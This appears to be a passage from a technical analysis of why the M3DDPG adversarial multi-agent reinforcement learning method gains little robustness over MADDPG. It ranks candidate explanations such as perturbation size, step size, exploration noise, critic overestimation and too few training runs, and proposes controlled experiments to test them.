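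The best evidence against this explanation is that M3DDPG shows no clear advantage with continuous actions either. The predators in *SAJA* control their push directly, as do the robots in Tanabe and colleagues' tests, where M3DDPG did worse than a method with a fixed worst case. Action format could still account for part of the difference between papers. Researchers could test this by training MADDPG and M3DDPG on the same games in both formats, using a switch in OpenAI's code that replaces the five weights with a two-number push. The perturbations should be scaled so that the largest change in push is the same in both formats. In the softmax format, a perturbation of length ε changes the push by at most 1.41ε.

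### New partners differ in strategy

A partner from another training run may head for a different landmark, guard a different side or use a different code. Li and colleagues warn that M3DDPG can still fail against opponents whose strategies differ drastically from those in training.

In cooperative navigation, the invented actor above settles 0.02 from its usual landmark when shifted by 0.1 throughout the episode, while two random landmarks are 1.04 apart on average. Training against such shifts prepares its teammates for a partner that stops slightly off target, but they may meet one that goes to a different landmark, about fifty times further away. This comparison is an inference from a made-up actor, but a trained actor that holds its position well would produce a similar result.

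There is direct evidence for both MADDPG, from Matiisen and colleagues' test with scripted partners, and M3DDPG, from its teams' scores in Sun and colleagues' physical deception experiments. However, ROMAX did better in cross-play even though its perturbation radius was at most 0.1. Small perturbations can apparently help agents indirectly against opponents they did not train with, perhaps by making them better at the game in general.

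A test could move gradually from the usual partner to the stranger. In each situation, compute the action $a_{\text{usual}}$ of the partner from training and the action $a_{\text{new}}$ of a partner from another run, and let the partner play

$$(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{usual}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{new}}$$

If M3DDPG outperforms MADDPG at λ = 0.05 but not at λ = 1, its training works as designed, and the partners at λ = 1 are too different from those in training. If it has no advantage at any λ, the modest gains have another cause.

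### One step size doesn't suit every task

Sun and colleagues attribute M3DDPG's poor results to its step size, which they say might be too small to matter in one game and large enough to disrupt learning in another.

Better evidence that the right size varies comes from single robots. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained agents whose executed action was a mixture:

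$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

where a is the agent's own action and $\bar a$ an adversary's. With α = 0.2, reward in the training environment fell sharply on some tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. With α = 0.01 it stayed at the level of ordinary training. But when the researchers changed physical properties such as the robot's mass, the stronger adversary gave the better results in most environments. Between 0 and 0.2, ordinary reward generally fell as α rose, though not steadily, so there was no simple rule for finding the best value.

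Liu and colleagues' remedy adjusts α during training by comparing the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's with a running average of that distance. The formula raises α when the two actions are closer than usual, but the accompanying text describes the reverse. They report that this method does better than ordinary training when the environment changes. That supports adversarial training with an adaptive perturbation size, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of adapting the size from the benefit of having an adversary.

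The physics of the particle environments suggests that Li and colleagues' search over α values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 was coarser than it looks. If they used the fixed-length rule, 0.001 was practically MADDPG and 0.01 had little effect on movement, so only 0.1 could have made much difference. If they used the plain gradient, whose steps grow with the rewards, the same α could produce much longer steps in predator-prey than in physical deception, where rewards are differences between distances in a small arena.

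No published experiment measures M3DDPG's performance over a fine range of step sizes in these games. Such a sweep would test about seven values for each of the three step rules and choose a setting separately for each game. If seven settings are equally good, the best-looking one will score about 1.35 standard errors above its true value by luck, so the chosen setting has to be retrained with new random seeds. MADDPG should get the same amount of tuning. If a tuned M3DDPG still only matches a tuned MADDPG, step size doesn't explain the modest gains.

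### Exploration noise already trains some tolerance

The exploration noise in every MADDPG agent's actions may already provide much of the tolerance that M3DDPG is meant to add.

The noise is large compared with typical perturbations. Li, Mao and colleagues, who attribute MADDPG's tolerance of disturbed actions to the noise, used a default noise level of 0.1. If that is the standard deviation for each component, a two-component action ends up more than 0.1 from the actor's choice 61% of the time. The noisy softmax can move actions further. When an actor scores two options equally and the softmax temperature is 1, the noise makes the first option's weight equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

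Exploration noise, unlike M3DDPG's action perturbations, also affects what happens in the game. Because actions have so few components, the noise often points partly in a harmful direction.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues fits this explanation. They added random noise to all agents' next actions when computing the critic's target. In cooperative navigation, they tried several noise levels with ten runs each, and none improved performance significantly. They suspect that the other agents' constantly changing policies already supply similar randomness. But they measured ordinary reward, not the loss under attack, so the noise could have made the agents more robust without raising the measured reward.

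Researchers could test whether exploration noise explains the small gains by training MADDPG and M3DDPG with three levels of noise, including one that fades to zero well before training ends, and then exposing all the agents to the same shifts. If noise is the reason, M3DDPG's advantage should be largest where the noise faded. The opposite result, or no pattern, would be evidence against this explanation.

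### Pessimism may be correcting an overconfident critic

Critics commonly overestimate values, and M3DDPG's lower targets could be compensating for this. Its small gains may therefore not come from robustness to other agents at all.

An actor trained to raise Q tends to pick actions that the critic overestimates, just as a search for the worst case tends to pick actions that the critic underestimates. The critic's target uses the Q of the actor's chosen action, so the overestimate passes into the next estimate. Underestimates spread less because the actor tends to avoid the actions they affect.

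To counter this, MATD3, Ackermann and colleagues' multi-agent version of TD3, gives each agent two centralized critics and uses the lower estimate in the target

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\min_{k=1,2}Q_{i,k}'(x',a_1',\dots,a_N')$$

where the next actions include the added noise. If the two critics' errors are independent with standard deviation σ, taking the lower estimate subtracts 0.56σ on average. The deduction is therefore largest where the critics are least certain.

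Ackermann and colleagues first checked whether MADDPG overestimates returns. They lengthened cooperative navigation to 200 steps and compared the critics' estimates with the rewards that followed from the same states. Over five runs, MADDPG's estimates tended to be too high, especially early in training. Some runs did not overestimate, but those that did ended with clearly worse policies. MATD3's estimates were too low, and its actual returns were higher than MADDPG's.

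MATD3 was compared with MADDPG on six particle tasks, with 20 trials each. In cooperative navigation, MATD3 learned faster but ended at a similar level. In the speaker-and-listener task, its final result was significantly better. In direct matches on the four competitive games, MATD3 won keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey but lost covert communication.

MATD3 trains without adversarial perturbations, yet it beats MADDPG in three of the four games that Li and colleagues used to show M3DDPG's robustness. Beating MADDPG in those games is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to be robust, since the gain could come from a better critic alone.

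But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the double critics, because MATD3 also updates its actors only once for every two critic updates. Ackermann and colleagues found that these less frequent updates helped in every environment except covert communication, where they leave Alice and Bob's code unchanged for longer and make Eve's job easier. The researchers also tuned MATD3's settings but used the published settings for MADDPG.

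Single-agent research suggests the same. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced RARL, reports that agents trained with an adversary beat the baseline even when no adversary was present. Better learning could explain this result just as well as robustness. On the Ant task, Tanabe and colleagues gained far more by switching from DDPG to TD3 than by changing the minimax method.

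The claim that M3DDPG corrects overestimation is still an inference. M3DDPG lowers its value estimates most where Q changes steeply with the other agents' actions, and nobody has shown that overestimation is greatest there.

### A control with double critics and random perturbations

An experiment with six kinds of agent could separate three possible sources of M3DDPG's gains: the direction of the perturbation, the variety that any perturbation adds, and the correction of overestimated values.

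| Critics per agent | Others' actions unchanged | Others' actions moved in a random direction | Others' actions moved down the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | MADDPG | MADDPG with random shifts | M3DDPG |
| Two, lower estimate used | MADDPG with double critics | Double critics and random shifts | M3DDPG with double critics |

The random shifts must have the same length as the gradient steps, apply to the same agents and enter both the critic's target and the actor's update. All six versions should update the actors on the same schedule, so that MATD3's delayed updates don't confound the comparison. In the version that combines both ideas, the algorithm can compute a separate gradient step for each of the two critics before taking the lower value. This comes closer to the worst case than one step shared by both critics.

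If random shifts do as well as gradient steps, searching for harmful directions adds nothing. If M3DDPG's lead over MADDPG disappears once both have double critics, the gain probably came from correcting overestimation. If M3DDPG still beats both other methods in the last column, that would be the first good evidence that the minimax part works as intended.

A seventh version would make this interpretation more reliable by lowering the critic's target as much as M3DDPG does while leaving the actor's update as in MADDPG. The actor would then learn from pessimistic values without training on shifted actions. Recording the critics' estimates alongside actual returns, as Ackermann and colleagues did, would show whether the lower targets made the estimates more accurate or merely too low.

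### Too few training runs to see a difference of 3%

The experiments may also be too small to measure the gains. Suppose two methods differ by Δ and single episodes have a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

$$n\approx2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\Big)^2\approx15.7\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\Big)^2$$

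episodes for each method. In the predator-prey of *SAJA*, episodes vary by about 70 points around an average of 135, and 3% of that average is 4 points. That requires roughly 4,700 episodes per method, compared with the 2,500 in the paper. Comparing how much two methods *lose* under attack involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the requirement to about 9,400. Playing all methods from the same starting positions reduces these numbers to the extent that the same starts are easy or hard for every method.

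In some games, detecting a small difference between methods takes many more episodes. In Sun and colleagues' physical deception game, the team trained with M3DDPG averaged 0.248 against opponents trained with MADDPG, with a standard error of 0.020 over 250 episodes. The standard deviation of single-episode scores is therefore about 0.32, and a 3% difference would take about 28,000 episodes to detect.

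Episodes are cheap to simulate, so the harder limit is the number of training runs. With m runs and n episodes per run, the variance of a method's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{m\,n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ describes how much finished policies differ between runs. More episodes shrink only the second term. The table shows what the first term alone requires, for several guesses at how much runs vary.

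| Variation between runs, as a share of the average | Runs per method to detect 3% | Smallest difference that 5 runs can detect | Smallest difference that 20 runs can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17 | 6% | 3% |
| 5% | 45 | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 176 | 20% | 9% |
| 20% | 699 | 40% | 18% |

No paper on M3DDPG reports the variation between runs separately for its particle tasks. This variation is probably not small, because Ackermann and colleagues found that overestimation harms only some MADDPG runs. If it were 10%, the five seeds used in the ROMAX paper would be enough to reliably detect only differences of 20% or more. ROMAX's advantage in predator-prey is larger than that, but most of the differences between M3DDPG and MADDPG are not.

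The scoring method can also make a real effect look smaller. In OpenAI's cooperative navigation, the collision penalty doesn't exclude the agent itself, so every agent loses a point at every step for colliding with itself. Each of the three agents receives the sum of all three rewards, so their combined score includes a fixed loss of 225 points per 25-step episode. Han and colleagues' MADDPG score of −388.59 is about the right size for a combined score. If it is the combined score, M3DDPG's lead of 22 points under attack is 4% of MADDPG's whole score but 7% of the part that any policy could influence.

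A study could test whether the gain is really small by training 50 runs of each method on one game and reporting the variation between runs. The networks are small enough to make this practical. A difference of, say, 1% with a narrow margin of error would show that the gain is small and rule out lack of data as the explanation.

### How the explanations rank

The two best-supported explanations both concern the size of the perturbation. First, small shifts do little harm to undefended agents, according to both the physics and the one direct measurement. Second, unfamiliar partners differ from familiar ones by far more than a small shift. M3DDPG therefore prepares agents for mostly harmless deviations but not for those that do real damage. The first explanation applies to tests with small shifts and the second to cross-play, which together account for most of the published results.

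The next explanation is the shortage of training runs. There are clearly too few to distinguish a gain of 3% from no gain, but the true effect could be larger or smaller than the published figures.

Step size ranks fourth among the possible explanations. Li et al. and Sun et al. both describe M3DDPG as sensitive to it, and in the single-robot results the best size varies between tasks. Without a sweep of step sizes in the particle environments, though, nobody knows how much better a well-tuned M3DDPG would perform there.

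Overestimation is well documented in MADDPG, so it is a serious alternative explanation for M3DDPG's gains, but it ranks below step size because its link to M3DDPG is still a guess. Exploration noise is plausible for the same reason that small shifts are harmless, but the one study that credits it didn't test the claim separately. The action format has the least support, since OpenAI's environment carries out small shifts by default and M3DDPG has done no better with continuous actions.

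The ranking of these explanations could change quickly. Measuring how much performance plain MADDPG loses as ε grows requires no new defence, and a steep loss at ε = 0.1 would undermine the explanation now ranked first.
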